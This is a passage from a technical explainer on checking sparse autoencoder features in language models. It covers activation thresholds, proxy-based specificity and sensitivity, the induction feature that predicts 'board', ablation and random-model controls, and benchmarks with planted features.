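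1. Remove a fixed number of the weakest on each token.
2. Remove those below a set percentage of each feature's own maximum.
3. Remove the lowest percentiles of each feature's activations.
4. Remove everything below one threshold that is the same for all features.

The common threshold worked best, probably because the decoder's directions all have the same length, so the size of an activation is also the distance it moves the reconstruction. But some features have activations about ten times as large as others on average, so a threshold that does little harm overall could remove most of the activity of a feature that is always weak.

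With this method, Riggs and Brinkmann could halve the number of active features per token while raising prediction loss by about 0.08, which means the probability the model gave the correct next token fell by about 8% on average. That is a small drop for removing half of the activations, which supports the claim that the large ones matter most. But both reconstruction and prediction got worse, so the weak activations were not just noise. Riggs and Brinkmann say they had hoped for the opposite result.

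Plateaus may explain why the effect was not smaller. Removing one weak activation may leave the model's state within a stable region, while removing half of all active features at once may push it out. The test also covers only one small model, with few later layers to correct the change. An average over all text could also hide a large effect for a rare concept.

Riggs and Brinkmann also tried to prevent weak activations during training by penalising the square root of each activation instead of the activation itself. Reducing an activation from 0.01 to zero lowers the usual penalty by 0.01 but the new one by 0.1. The median activation rose from 0.28 to 0.43, and reconstructions improved for the same number of active features, except in the sparsest SAEs. Taking the square root twice made the results worse.

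The JumpReLU SAEs of Rajamanoharan and colleagues learn a separate positive threshold for each feature during training. This is safer than applying a threshold after training, because the other features can adapt to the missing values. For the same reason, researchers should calculate specificity and the weighted share on the activations that remain after the threshold, and report the threshold they used.

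### What mid-level activations reveal

Studies of image models have repeatedly found that labels based on the highest activations fit lower activations less well. *CLIP-Dissect* (2022), which introduces an automatic way to describe neurons, tested its descriptions on images from a wider range of activations. The descriptions matched the top 0.1% of images quite well, but the top 1% and 5% included concepts only slightly related to them. Descriptions of colours fit the wider range better than descriptions of more complex concepts.

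Part of this decline is arithmetic. If only 0.1% of the images show a concept, at most a tenth of the top 1% can show it, even for a perfect detector. The paper makes a similar point about its own image set. An SAE feature partly avoids the problem because it can be inactive on most images, whereas a fixed percentage always includes some images, whether or not they are relevant.

*Towards a fuller understanding of neurons with Clustered Compositional Explanations* (2023) divides each neuron's activations into ranges and labels each range separately. The researchers inspected 128 randomly chosen units by hand. About 85% responded to unrelated concepts somewhere in their activation range, and about 15% responded to related concepts at every level. An earlier study had found that only 31% of neurons were polysemantic at their highest activations. The two figures aren't strictly comparable, since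 a unit with several labels has more chances to be counted as polysemantic, but the gap is large enough to matter.

Sometimes the strongest activations aren't the most typical. Haider, Rizwan and colleagues (2025), in *Neurons Speak in Ranges*, recorded the activations of neurons in several language models on texts from known categories. For each category, a neuron's activations formed a roughly bell-shaped curve, and in the neurons most relevant to a category these curves often overlapped little. One neuron in a Llama model was associated with science and technology news. Texts near the middle of that category's range were about microprocessors. Those at the upper end mixed in business topics such as subscription plans, and those at the lower end mixed in world news and sports.

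An expected-value plot would be misleading for a neuron that can have positive and negative activations, because zero doesn't mean "inactive". Adding 100 to every activation would change the weighted share without changing how well the neuron separates the topics. The plot suits SAE features and neurons that follow a ReLU, where zero has a clear meaning.

Haider and colleagues used the ranges to remove a concept from a model, suppressing each neuron's activations only when they fell within a set number of standard deviations of the neuron's mean for that concept. This did less damage to other concepts than switching off the whole neuron, by up to 25 percentage points. Fereidouni and colleagues applied a related method to SAE features. Their method multiplies each activation by one minus the probability that an activation of that level came from the unwanted concept. If an activation of 3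 is equally likely under that concept and one other, it is halved to 1.5.

Methods that used a unit's activation level mostly worked better than setting the whole unit to zero, for both SAE features and neurons. SAE features gave better results than neurons in 38 of 40 comparisons with the probability method, but in only 19 of 40 when the researchers set whole units to zero. A feature's activation level therefore carries information about which concept is present, and discarding weak activations may lose some of it.

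Activations with almost no weight can also expose a model's mistakes. O'Mahony, Nikolov and O'Sullivan (2024), in *Towards Utilising a Range of Neural Activations for Comprehending Representational Associations*, trained a classifier on images of squares, ovals and hearts. They arranged the training data so that squares tended to appear on the left, which gave the classifier a misleading clue. The six images with the highest scores for "square" were all large squares, with no sign that position mattered. They then drew six random images with scores near zero. Three were other shapes on the left, which suggests their position had raised their scores.

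Six images is a small sample, but the researchers had built the bias into the data, so they knew what there was to find. They then used mid-level images to retrain classifiers on two sets of real photographs, which improved accuracy on images that didn't fit the misleading pattern. Images with scores near zero would be practically invisible in an expected-value plot. The plot shows where a feature's total activation comes from, but a researcher looking for errors should also read examples from the levels where the bars are low.

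## One feature checked in full: the feature that predicts "board"

Kissane, Krzyzanowski and colleagues (2024), in *Interpreting Attention Layer Outputs with Sparse Autoencoders*, closely followed Bricken and colleagues' method to check a feature that predicts the token "board" in a two-layer language model. The SAE has about 16,000 features and reconstructs the combined output of the eight attention heads in the model's second layer. Attention heads carry information from earlier tokens to later ones, so the concept is a relation between tokens, which a list of characters can't define.

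### Induction

The feature predicts "board" by induction. Olsson, Elhage and colleagues (2022), in *In-context Learning and Induction Heads*, define this as completing a sequence of the form A B … A with B. Suppose a text mentions a blackboard, which the model receives as the tokens "black" and "board", and "black" occurs again later. Two attention heads then work together:

1. At "board", a head in the first layer copies in the information that the previous token was "black".
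2. At the second "black", a head in the second layer searches for earlier tokens that came after "black", and finds "board".
3. This head copies "board" to the current position, which makes "board" more probable as the next token.

The rule works for any pair of tokens. Olsson and colleagues also describe a fuzzy form, in which the tokens only have to be similar. For example, "Black" with a capital letter might also lead the model to predict "board".

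### The label and the proxy

Kissane and colleagues based their label, "'board' is next by induction", on three observations. The feature was active on repeated tokens, it raised the score of "board" more than that of any other token, and much of its direction belonged to head 1.6, a known induction head. Since the effect on "board" helped them choose the label, it can't independently confirm it.

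The strict version of their proxy is positive at a token if the same token occurred earlier in the text and "board" came straight after it:

$$\text{proxy}(i) = 1 \ \text{ if } \ t_j = t_i \ \text{ and } \ t_{j+1} = \text{board} \ \text{ for some } j < i$$

Small choices in such a rule matter. In the researchers' examples, "board" is the end of a longer word, such as "chalkboard" or "motherboard". If the proxy also accepted "board" as a separate word, one mention of "the board" would make every later "the" a positive case, even though "board" seldom follows "the".

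The proxy also accepts some fuzzy cases. It matters which ones, and whether the researchers chose them before seeing where the feature was active. If they added capital letters because the feature was active on "Black", for example, the proxy's agreement with the feature on the same text would be circular. They clearly didn't widen the rule to cover every fuzzy case, because some of the remaining false positives are fuzzy cases too.

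### False positives at weak activation

The specificity plot shows mostly "board" induction at strong activations and many false positives at weak ones. Kissane and colleagues first gave two explanations for the false positives: the proxy is imperfect, or the SAE is too small. The paper adds a third, interference between features.

They have direct evidence only for the first. When they read false positives at medium activation, they found fuzzy induction that the proxy had missed. This doesn't explain the weakest activations, which they didn't report reading in the same way.

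The model may need an induction feature for each of the roughly 50,000 tokens in its vocabulary, and the SAE may be too small to include them all. If the missing features explain the weak activations, the "board" feature should sometimes be weakly active when induction predicts a different token. In a test on a random sequence of tokens repeated once, the feature was active only where induction predicted "board". The result is some evidence against this explanation, but one sequence contains few of the 50,000 tokens.

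The expected-value plot shows that most of the feature's total activation falls on "board" induction. The researchers give no percentage, so "most" could mean 55% or 95%. Weighting by activation is easier to justify here than in a deep model, because only the second layer's neurons come between this attention layer and the output. The researchers separately blocked the feature's direct path to the output and its path through those neurons. The direct path mattered more, and effects along it are nearly proportional to activation.

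### The 68 false negatives

In a dataset of 1 million tokens, the proxy was positive while the feature was inactive in 68 cases. Kissane and colleagues read all of them and concluded that "board" was clearly the wrong prediction in every case, often because induction more strongly favored another token. In one example, from program code, an opening bracket and quotation mark come before "board" once and before "on" in several later lines, so "on" is a better guess even though the pattern for "board" is present.

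Calculating sensitivity requires the number of cases the feature detected as well as this count. With 612 detections, sensitivity would be 90%, and with 32 it would be 32%. The researchers also report a correlation of 0.50 between the feature's activation and the proxy over 1 million tokens. For a rare concept, the squared correlation is approximately sensitivity multiplied by two factors that are each at most 1, so sensitivity is at least about 0.50², or 25%.

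We can roughly estimate sensitivity by assuming values for those two factors. If 90% of the squared activation falls on the concept, and activations on true positives are exponentially distributed, which makes the evenness factor one half, then sensitivity is 0.25/(0.9 × 0.5), or about 56%. The feature would then have detected about 85 cases and missed 68. Other assumptions would change this estimate considerably, but 68 misses in a million tokens may not be few compared with the number of detections.

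After reading the misses, the researchers also changed the label from "this token came before 'board' earlier" to "this token came before 'board' earlier, and 'board' is a good guess now". The second label may well describe the feature better, but they applied the stricter standard only to the misses. Some of the detected cases may also be places where "board" is a poor guess, and these would count as false positives under the new label.

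### Rival labels and effects on predictions

Kissane and colleagues also tested two other labels that would fit many of the same examples. One is that the feature responds to induction in general, whatever the next token is. The repeated random sequence counts against this, since every token in its second half is a case of induction. It also counts against the other, simpler label, that the feature is active anywhere after "board" has occurred.

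The researchers also tested whether the feature is active whenever the model expects "board". They wrote sentences in which "board" is easy to predict without induction, such as one about a student running her fingernails down a "chalk…". The feature stayed inactive, but became active when they mentioned a chalkboard earlier in the sentence. Such pairs are strong evidence because they change little except the property being tested, but a handful of handwritten sentences can't show how often the result holds.

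The researchers set the feature to zero over 10 million tokens and measured how much worse the model's predictions became. Of the total increase in loss, 82% came from places where "board" was the correct next token. This shows that the model uses the feature mainly to predict "board", but a feature for "board" in general would give the same result, so the test doesn't show that induction is involved. The percentage also doesn't measure how large the total increase was.

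The evidence for induction comes from tracing the feature back through the model. Head 1.6 accounted for 94% of the variation in the feature's activation. Most of the head's contribution came from earlier "board" tokens, rising to over 99.9% at activations above 5. In one example, the researchers broke the repetition by replacing the first "motherboard" with "chalkboard". They swapped internal values between the two versions and found that the feature depended on a first-layer head that attends to the previous token, as step 1 of the induction mechanism requires. They did not trace the full mechanism.

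### Hundreds of similar features

The same SAE has 586 features whose directions come mainly from head 1.6. Kissane and colleagues tested them automatically. For each feature, they found the token it promotes most and took 200 texts containing that token. The feature should be inactive the first time a given token comes before the promoted token, and active when the same token comes before it again. A feature passed if it was active in more than 60% of the places where it should be. Of the 586 features, 450 passed, compared with 3 of 500 features to which the head contributed little.

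Unlike the count of 68, this test's result comes with a total to compare it against, but the threshold is lenient because a feature can pass while missing nearly 40% of its cases. In *Attention SAEs Scale to GPT-2 Small* (2024), the same researchers repeated the test on one layer of a larger model, where 117 of 158 candidates passed and none of the comparison features did. They warn that they may have overlooked some kinds of feature because they already knew which kinds to expect. The review *Understanding AI from the Inside* (2026) describes induction heads as parts of larger circuits in which many features interact across layers, so searching by a single head may miss some induction features.

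### Questions and pets

Kissane and colleagues examined two more features of the two-layer model in detail. One is active in questions that start with "Which" and promotes the question mark. The other is active in texts about pets and promotes words related to pets. Specificity was high for both at strong activations, but their proxies are cruder than the one for "board".

| Label | Proxy | Likely errors |
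|---|---|---|
| "board" is next by induction | The token came before "board" earlier, plus some fuzzy cases | Other fuzzy cases; places where another token is a better guess |
| In a question starting with "Which" | The first 10 tokens after "Which", stopping at punctuation | Long questions; lowercase "which"; sentences that aren't questions |
| In a text about pets | Every token after a word from a handwritten list | Passing mentions; texts about pets that use none of the words |

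The "Which" proxy stops four words before the end of the question "Which of the two candidates for the vacant seat on the council has more support?", so a feature that is correctly active to the end gets four false positives. The proxy also matches "Which is why I left", which isn't a question. The researchers read the false positives at activations between 2 and 4, and all of them were questions with a lowercase "which".

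The pet proxy has a more serious problem because it marks everything after the first listed word as text about pets. If a 1,000-token article about office life mentions a dog at token 100, activations anywhere in the remaining 900 tokens count as correct, so high specificity is weak evidence. The proxy also misses everything before the first listed word, even in a veterinary manual.

The feature and the proxy may share a mistake. At activations above 2, words from the researchers' handwritten list account for over 90% of the variation in the top attention head's contribution to the feature. Kissane and colleagues reasonably take this as an explanation of how the model computes the feature. But a feature that detected only those words, and not the topic, would agree with the proxy just as well. *Auditing Proxy-Based Validation Across Text Spans* (2026) describes a related problem called "mismatch",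 in which the proxy measures something other than the intended concept and the score being tested follows both. For a pets feature, a researcher could distinguish word detection from topic detection with one passage about a frightened animal at the vet that uses none of the listed words, and another about a hot dog stand, which contains "dog" but isn't about pets.

Rules also fit less well in other models when a concept depends on more context. *TRAIL-UKB* (2026) fitted short rules to 7,167 SAE features of a model trained on disease histories, and scored them on held-out data with a weighted version of the Matthews correlation. The median score was 1.00 for features that mark a single event, 0.51 for those that combine an event with other illnesses, and 0.32 for those that also depend on timing. The rules came from the features' own activity, so they aren't independent proxies. A low score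 could mean that the set of possible rules was too limited or that the feature has no simple meaning.

Kissane and colleagues say that some correlations for their own features were lower than they had hoped, and that they spent a lot of time reading disagreements by hand. They suggest having a language model mark the concept instead, which would help most with pets and least with "board".

### A procedure for checking a feature

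1. Write the label from one set of documents and keep another set for testing, as Oikarinen and colleagues recommend. Report the exact wording, how it treats borderline cases, and the evidence behind it, including any output weights.
2. Write the proxy before running the feature on the test documents. Report the code, how often the proxy is positive, and its error rate on a sample that somebody has labelled by hand.
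3. Run the feature and the proxy on the test documents. Report all four counts, the number of documents, specificity, sensitivity and the correlation.
4. Draw the specificity plot and the expected-value plot. Report the specificity at each activation level and the concept's share of the total activation.
5. Have somebody read a random sample of disagreements without knowing the activations. Mix in agreements and unrelated texts as controls. In Tian and colleagues' check of misses, annotators rated all 16 unrelated texts as unrelated or only weakly related, which shows that they weren't simply accepting everything. Report the judgments separately and leave the original counts unchanged.
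6. List the most plausible rival labels and write texts on which they make different predictions. Report the number of texts and every result, including failures.
7. Set the feature to zero. Report the change in loss where the label predicts an effect and everywhere else, in absolute terms as well as percentages, and compare it with the change for another feature that is active about as often.
8. If any step leads to a new label or proxy, repeat the measurements on documents that nobody has used yet. Report the results for both versions.

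## What a good match with a proxy does not prove

Specificity, sensitivity and correlation compare a feature with text, so even perfect results wouldn't show whether the model uses the feature, or whether a neuron or a random direction would have matched the proxy just as well. Some of the benchmark scores that researchers cite as evidence that an SAE has found the model's real features don't track whether it has, even in artificial data where the true features are known.

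### Output weights, ablation and pinning

SAE training ignores a feature's effect on the model's output, so that effect is fresh evidence about the label. Bricken and colleagues measured it for the Arabic feature in three ways. They began with the feature's output weights, which give the amount that one unit of activation adds to the score of each possible next token:

$$w_i = d_i\, W_{\text{down}}\, \pi\, L\, W_{\text{unembed}}$$

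Here $d_i$ is the feature's direction, $W_{\text{down}}$ holds the neurons' output weights, and $W_{\text{unembed}}$ turns the model's internal state into token scores. Together, $\pi$ and $L$ approximate a rescaling step, with $\pi$ removing the mean and $L$ adjusting the scale. Adding the same number to every score leaves the probabilities unchanged, so the researchers shift each feature's weights to make their median zero.

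For the Arabic feature, most tokens have weights near zero. A small separate group has much higher weights and appears to consist of Arabic characters and bytes that often form the first half of an Arabic letter.

These weights could overstate the feature's effect if its activations are too small to matter, if it is active only where other features make Arabic very improbable, or if the approximation of the rescaling step is poor. To rule this out, the researchers removed the feature from real passages, which is called ablation. They ran the model as far as its neurons, subtracted the feature's activation times its direction at every token, and then ran the rest of the model. In one short passage, this made every Arabic token less probable and the full stop more probable. In the passages they published, the only tokens the feature made less likely were punctuation marks that Arabic shares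 with other scripts.

Ablation can understate a feature's importance when several features do the same job, as they do for Arabic. Suppose two features each add 3 to the log-odds of an Arabic token, and the token's total log-odds are 4, which gives it a probability of 98%. Removing either feature lowers the probability to 73% and raises the loss by 0.30, but removing both lowers it to 12% and raises the loss by 2.11. The loss increases from the two separate ablations add up to only 28% of the increase from removing both.

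The last test, pinning, holds a feature at a high value. Bricken and colleagues gave the model the numbers from 1 to 10, which it would normally continue by counting, and set the Arabic feature to its highest observed activation. The model then produced text that fitted the Arabic label. Pinning shows what a feature can cause, but only in unnatural conditions, since the Arabic feature would not normally be active in a list of numbers. Ablation measures the feature's contribution to ordinary text. Because all three results agree, there is little doubt that this model uses the feature to predict Arabic.

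If removing a feature has only a small effect, that effect needs a comparison, because removing any active feature changes the output somewhat. *Evaluating Sparse Autoencoders in a Structured Continuous Model* proposes repeating the intervention with randomly chosen features and reporting confidence intervals for both. The effect supports the feature's label only if it is clearly larger than the effects of the random features or falls more precisely on the predicted tokens.

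### Where to measure the effect

A feature is active on many tokens, and its effect differs between them. Researchers who want a single number often measure the effect on the token where the feature is most active. Noël (2026), in *Where You Measure Decides What You Measure*, points out that the choice of token then depends on the SAE. Noël matched similar features across six published SAEs for the same layer of Gemma 2 2B. Depending on the pair of SAEs, the matched features were most active on the same token 30% to 48% of the time.

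To test how much the choice of tokens matters, Noël trained six SAEs from the same random start, so each feature began as the same direction in all six, and changed one training choice in each. When Noël measured each SAE on tokens selected using that SAE, feature-specific differences between SAEs made up 7.6% of the variation in measured effects. When Noël measured all six on the same tokens, that share fell to about zero. In Gemma 3 1B it fell from 11.9% to 2.4%, so most of the apparent differences came from the choice of tokens in both cases.

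Differences between tokens for the same feature accounted for 67.4% of the variation. Activation strength explained almost none of these differences, but the test covered only tokens chosen for strong activation, so it doesn't show that weak activations matter as much as strong ones. The SAEs were also small, each trained on 12 million tokens. Even so, a single ablation figure is hard to interpret unless the researcher says where it comes from. The Arabic passages avoid this problem because they show the effect on every token.

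### The closest neuron and a second model

An SAE would have added little if one of the model's neurons already responded to Arabic script. Bricken and colleagues first looked at the 20 strongest examples for every neuron. Only one neuron had any Arabic among its examples, and it had just one Arabic example and 18 English ones.

The feature's direction also combines many neurons, with coefficients of at least 0.1 in magnitude on 27 of them. The three largest coefficients in magnitude are negative. The feature could still be a sharper version of one neuron, so the researchers searched about 40 million tokens for the neuron whose activations correlated best with the feature's. The best match was the neuron described earlier, which responds to a mixture of non-English languages. Its output weights also fit that description, since many of the tokens it promotes most are Russian or Korean, and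 its weights for Arabic tokens are only slightly positive on average.

Sharing one neuron among these languages makes sense as a way to save neurons, since a text is rarely in two of them at once. It also means nobody would have found the Arabic feature by labelling neurons one at a time. But single neurons are a weak baseline. A simple classifier trained to detect Arabic, or a random combination of neurons, would be a stronger one.

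The matching feature in the second transformer, whose activations correlate at 0.91 with the original's, also promotes Arabic tokens. Across the whole vocabulary, the two features' output weights agree less than their activations do, because most tokens have small weights that look like noise. Bricken and colleagues suggest that these small weights are interference from other features, which would explain why they differ between the models.

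Two models trained on the same text could share a feature because of the text alone, so a match between them doesn't prove that the feature matters to either. Finding the same feature again is still informative, because many features don't reappear even within one model. Noël cites Paulo and Belrose's finding that SAEs trained on identical data from different random starts share only about 30% of their features. *Representational Atoms in Neural Networks* (2026) compared 40 combinations of dataset, model and SAE, and found that those with more stable features also tended to have more monosemantic ones (rank correlation 0.71). This correlation is between averages, so a particular stable feature can still be polysemantic.

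### SAEs of untrained models

If an SAE finds convincing features in a model that has learned nothing, the features must come from the text or the model's design. Bricken and colleagues tested for this by shuffling the weights of their one-layer transformer and training an SAE on the result. Automated interpretability scores clearly distinguished the real model from the shuffled one.

Heap, Lawson and colleagues (2025), in *Automated Interpretability Metrics Do Not Distinguish Trained and Random Transformers*, found that this separation largely disappears in bigger models. They trained SAEs on the Pythia models, which range from 70 million to 6.9 billion parameters, and on several altered versions:

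- The weights as they were before any training.
- Random weights with the same mean and variance as the trained ones.
- The same, but with the trained tables that convert between tokens and internal states left in place.
- The trained model with fresh random noise in place of each token's usual input, so that the same word looked different every time.

A language model labelled 100 features from each SAE and then judged whether marked tokens fitted the labels. In the largest model, the scores for random weights overlapped with those for trained weights, while the version with noisy inputs scored close to chance. In the smallest model, random weights scored noticeably lower. Heap and colleagues suspect that bigger SAEs have more specific features, which are easier to label whether or not the model is trained.

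The features themselves did differ. Heap and colleagues measured how widely each feature's activation was spread over different tokens, using entropy:

$$H = -\sum_t q_t \ln q_t$$

Here $q_t$ is the share of the feature's total activation in its strongest examples that falls on token $t$. A feature that responds to one token has an entropy of 0, and one that responds equally to eight tokens has an entropy of 2.08. In the trained models, entropy rose from layer to layer, as one would expect if later features were more abstract. With random weights, entropy stayed low because most features responded to one or a few tokens.

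An untrained model can produce such features because it still gives each token its own internal state. This is a particular problem for character-based proxies. A feature that responded only to a byte found mainly in Arabic letters would have high specificity for Arabic script, and an SAE could find it in a model that had never learned anything about Arabic. The "board" feature is harder to explain this way because it depends on earlier text. For Arabic, the output weights and the ablations provide the evidence that the model learned something.

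Retraining the SAE from another random start and checking whether the labelled feature reappears may help to tell the two cases apart. *Unstable Features, Reproducible Subspaces* (2026) reports that SAEs trained on a random GPT-2 also got high interpretability scores, but their features did not reappear when the researchers retrained the SAE in this way.

### Partly random SAEs

Another control keeps the trained model and makes part of the SAE random. In *Sanity Checks for Sparse Autoencoders*, Korznikov, Galichin and colleagues (2026) trained ordinary SAEs and three restricted kinds on Gemma 2 2B and Llama 3 8B. The first restricted kind had a frozen decoder, so every feature's direction stayed at its random starting value. The second had a nearly frozen decoder, in which each direction kept a cosine similarity of at least 0.8 with its starting value. The third had a frozen encoder, so training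 could change a feature's threshold but not the pattern it detected.

The table gives average results over three runs for one kind of SAE in layer 12 of Gemma 2 2B.

| SAE | Explained variance | Probing with one feature | Causal editing |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fully trained | 0.85 | 0.72 | 0.72 |
| Nearly frozen decoder | 0.79 | 0.66 | 0.73 |
| Frozen decoder | 0.57 | 0.69 | 0.55 |
| Frozen encoder | 0.48 | 0.64 | 0.64 |

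Explained variance measures how well the SAE rebuilds the model's activations, and a perfect copy scores 1. Probing measures how accurately a classifier can detect a concept using the best feature for that concept, and guessing scores 0.5. In causal editing, researchers copy some feature activations from one word to another, for example from "Tokyo" to "Paris". After a good edit, the model places Paris in Japan but still gives French as the language spoken there.

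Korznikov and colleagues also had a language model label 200 features of each kind and test the labels on new text. The nearly frozen SAE scored 0.88, against 0.90 for the fully trained one. They conclude that current tests can't confirm that an SAE has learned meaningful features, and present this as a criticism of the tests, not of SAEs in general.

The claim in the paper's summary that the baselines "match" trained SAEs is too strong. The summary's figures for probing (0.69 against 0.72) and causal editing (0.73 against 0.72) come from different baselines, and neither baseline does well on both in the table. Across all models and baselines, the fully trained SAE was significantly better in 21 of 30 comparisons on probing and 20 of 30 on causal editing. But the gaps are often small, and a score is weak evidence for a trained SAE when a partly random one scores nearly as well.

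The nearly frozen decoder is also less random than it sounds. Korznikov and colleagues calculate that the chance of a given direction lying within a cosine of 0.8 of any of the 73,728 starting directions is below $10^{-315}$. But a feature can align partly with a direction it cannot reach. A unit vector that keeps a cosine of 0.8 with its starting value has a remaining part of length

$$\sqrt{1 - 0.8^2} = 0.6$$

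Training can point the learned part of a feature in any direction at right angles to the starting direction. The feature can then have a cosine of 0.6 with something the model represents, whereas two random directions in this model typically have a cosine of about 0.02. Tightening the limit to 0.95 still leaves a learned part of 0.31. Under this stricter limit, the causal editing score fell only from 0.73 to 0.68, and the probing score only from 0.66 to 0.64.

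The frozen encoder is the most relevant baseline for a proxy, since the encoder determines which tokens activate a feature. About 30% of that SAE's features scored above 0.7 for interpretability, far fewer than one would expect from a trained SAE with an average of 0.90. The other two baselines have learned encoders, so their features could match a concept because of training.

A researcher could use the same control for a single label. For Arabic script, they would correlate every feature of a frozen-encoder SAE with the proxy on one set of documents, then measure the best feature again on another set. If its correlation were also about 0.74, the trained feature's 0.74 would be no evidence that SAE training had found anything special. A correlation near 0.2 would make the trained feature much more impressive. Korznikov and colleagues tested labels written by a language model and sets of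 labelled texts, so their results don't show which outcome is more likely for Arabic.

Noël compared an SAE's rarest features with equally rare ones from a dictionary of random directions. The effects of removing the trained features were 0.68 times as large as those of removing the random ones. But removing a more active feature changes the model's state more, and per unit of change, the trained features' effects were 1.69 times as large. A comparison with random features can therefore reverse depending on whether the researcher adjusts for the size of that change.

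### Models of board games

Controls can show that a score is too easy to achieve, but we can only check whether it tracks the truth in a setting where we know the truth. Karvonen and colleagues came close to this in 2024 with their chess and Othello models, where the proxy is the exact board position, computed by a program. They used two scores. Coverage is the highest F1 that any feature achieves for a board property at any threshold, averaged over the properties. Board reconstruction measures how well the whole position can be recovered using only features with a specificity of at least 95% for some property.

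SAEs trained on the real chess model scored considerably higher than SAEs trained on one with random weights, so these scores pass a control that automated interpretability scores can fail. Heap and colleagues suggest that the difference lies in the data. In ordinary text, a rare word often carries a specific meaning, so even an untrained model receives input already divided into meaningful parts. A list of chess moves doesn't name the pieces under attack, so a model has to work that out.

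Knowing a board's properties does not tell us which of them the model represents. A low coverage score could therefore mean that the SAE missed a property, or that the model never represented it.

### Data with planted features

Artificial data removes this doubt, because the researcher decides which features exist. *SynthSAEBench* plants 16,384 features, each a direction in a 768-dimensional space. A program creates each artificial activation by selecting about 34 features, giving each a strength, and adding them up. Two thirds of the features belong to hierarchies, in which a specific feature such as "golden retriever" can occur only with its parent "dog", and features with the same parent never occur together.

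The benchmark then scores each feature of an SAE as follows:

1. It finds the planted feature whose direction is most similar.
2. It counts how often the SAE feature is active and how often the planted one is present.
3. It calculates precision (specificity in this text), recall (sensitivity) and F1.
4. It averages each measure over all the SAE's features.

The planted feature thus serves as a proxy that makes no mistakes. The benchmark also matches by direction before it computes any scores, so it doesn't choose a match for its high F1.

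The best SAEs reached an average F1 of about 0.88. Simple classifiers trained directly on the 4,096 most common planted features reached 0.97, so the SAEs missed some of the available information. When more features could be active at once, sensitivity rose and specificity fell, as in the first-letter experiments. The SAEs had only 4,096 features of their own, which makes them more likely to mix several planted ones. The benchmark's designers chose this size because they think SAEs of real models are always too small as well.

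Reconstruction quality was a poor measure of whether an SAE had found the planted directions. Matching-pursuit SAEs, which pick features one at a time and subtract each before choosing the next, reconstructed the data best but had poor F1. When the researchers packed the planted directions more tightly, these SAEs' reconstruction improved while their F1 fell. The SAEs were apparently using chance overlaps between directions to reconstruct the data without identifying the directions themselves.

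Korznikov and colleagues found an even larger gap with 3,200 planted features in 100 dimensions. When some features were much more common than others, four kinds of SAE explained about 71% of the variance. Three of them recovered only 7–9% of the planted features, nearly all of them common, while TopK SAEs recovered 43%. On real activations, TopK SAEs had no such advantage over the partly random baselines.

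Planted features make the scoring exact, but the results still depend on how the researchers train the SAEs. In the original SynthSAEBench experiments, Matryoshka SAEs recovered the planted directions best of the five kinds tested. When Korznikov and colleagues ran four kinds on the same benchmark with their own settings, Matryoshka SAEs came last and TopK, which the original experiments did not include, came first. The two groups also measured recovery slightly differently. A ranking from planted data is therefore not enough to choose an SAE for a real model.

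### Which benchmark scores tracked the truth

Chanin (2026), in *Are Sparse Autoencoder Benchmarks Reliable?*, used the planted features to check the scores from the SAEBench tests. Chanin trained 35 SAEs, of five kinds at seven levels of sparsity, and measured how closely each one's directions matched the planted ones. A useful benchmark score should rank the SAEs in roughly the same order as this measurement does.

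Three of SAEBench's scores could be adapted to artificial data. Sparse probing is the classifier test that Korznikov and colleagues also used, here with one or more features. Targeted probe perturbation (TPP) trains a classifier for each of several related classes, such as professions, and removes the features that matter most to one classifier. The score is high if that classifier loses accuracy and the others don't. Spurious correlation removal (SCR) starts with a biased classifier, for example one trained on data in which all the doctors are men. It removes the features most closely tied to gender and measures how much of the bias disappears.

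The table shows the rank correlation between each score and the true quality of the SAEs. "Covered" concepts are among the 4,096 most common, which an SAE of this size could learn. The others are a control, and their correlations should be near zero.

| Score | Features used or removed | Covered concepts | Concepts not covered |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sparse probing | 1 | 0.70 | 0.01 |
| Sparse probing | 4 | 0.76 | 0.23 |
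| TPP | 10 | −0.03 | 0.42 |
| TPP | 500 | 0.60 | 0.71 |
| SCR | 10 | 0.65 | not tested |
| SCR | 500 | −0.64 | not tested |

Sparse probing tracked the truth reasonably well. TPP tracked it better for concepts that the SAEs could not have learned than for concepts they could have learned, which suggests that it measures something else. SCR worked moderately well when it removed ten features, but when it removed 500, it tended to rank better SAEs lower. Chanin also built a perfect SAE from the planted answers, and even with ten features removed, SCR ranked it below 11 of the 35 trained SAEs. On a real model, TPP and SCR scores fell during training when 500 features were removed, as if an untrained SAE were better.

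In sparse probing with 16 features, nearly every SAE detected single planted concepts with over 99% accuracy, although the SAEs differed widely in how well they had recovered the directions. With one feature, the correlation fell from 0.70 to 0.48 when the concept was a combination of planted features, such as "capital L or lowercase l". A label that seems simple to a person may be a combination for the model, and a single feature's match with a hand-written proxy is then a weaker guide to whether the SAE is good.

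Chanin could not check automated interpretability or causal editing this way, because both need real language. The nearly frozen SAEs came closest to the trained ones on these two scores, so we don't know whether the close results reflect a real similarity or an insensitive test. Probing with one feature is noisy. When Chanin repeated the test on one unchanged SAE, the scores varied so much that two single runs would have to differ by at least 0.035 to show a reliable difference. In the earlier table, the trained SAE and the best baseline differ by about 0.03. That figure is an average of three runs on a different SAE, so the comparison is rough, but it suggests that this version of the test is poor at detecting differences of that size. A newer version with 113 datasets instead of five was the most reliable score in the audit.

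### Is a causal role part of what "monosemantic" means?

All these tests are often said to show that a feature is monosemantic, though they measure different things. *Getting Monosemantic About Monosemanticity*, a paper at the 2026 machine-learning conference ICML, lists five criteria that researchers use:

- The unit is active on a coherent set of inputs.
- It reliably detects a particular concept.
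- A short description captures its behaviour.
- It plays a single causal role in the model's computation.
- Nobody can split it into smaller components.

According to the paper, some of these criteria are only inconclusive evidence that a unit is monosemantic, and others describe what makes a unit easy for people to understand. Only two conditions are part of what "monosemantic" means. The unit must correspond to a single causally relevant variable in the model's computation, and splitting it further must not improve the explanation at the chosen level of detail. On this view, even a perfect match with a proxy would be evidence that a unit is monosemantic but would not make it so.

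The argument assumes that the criteria can disagree about the same unit, and the evidence for this is strong. Heap and colleagues found features with clear labels and coherent inputs even in untrained models. The "AI self-disclaimer" feature described earlier had consistent top examples but produced contemplative prose when researchers strengthened it.

Disagreement alone doesn't show which criteria define "monosemantic". The argument also needs the premise that the word describes a unit's part in the model's computation. Many researchers, like this text, use it for a unit that responds to only one concept. A feature that detects Arabic perfectly but affects nothing later in the model is monosemantic by this input-based definition but not by the causal one. It could be used to flag Arabic text, but not to explain or change the model's behaviour. Both definitions are coherent, so the choice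 between them depends on the purpose. A researcher can avoid the dispute by reporting detection and causal effect separately.

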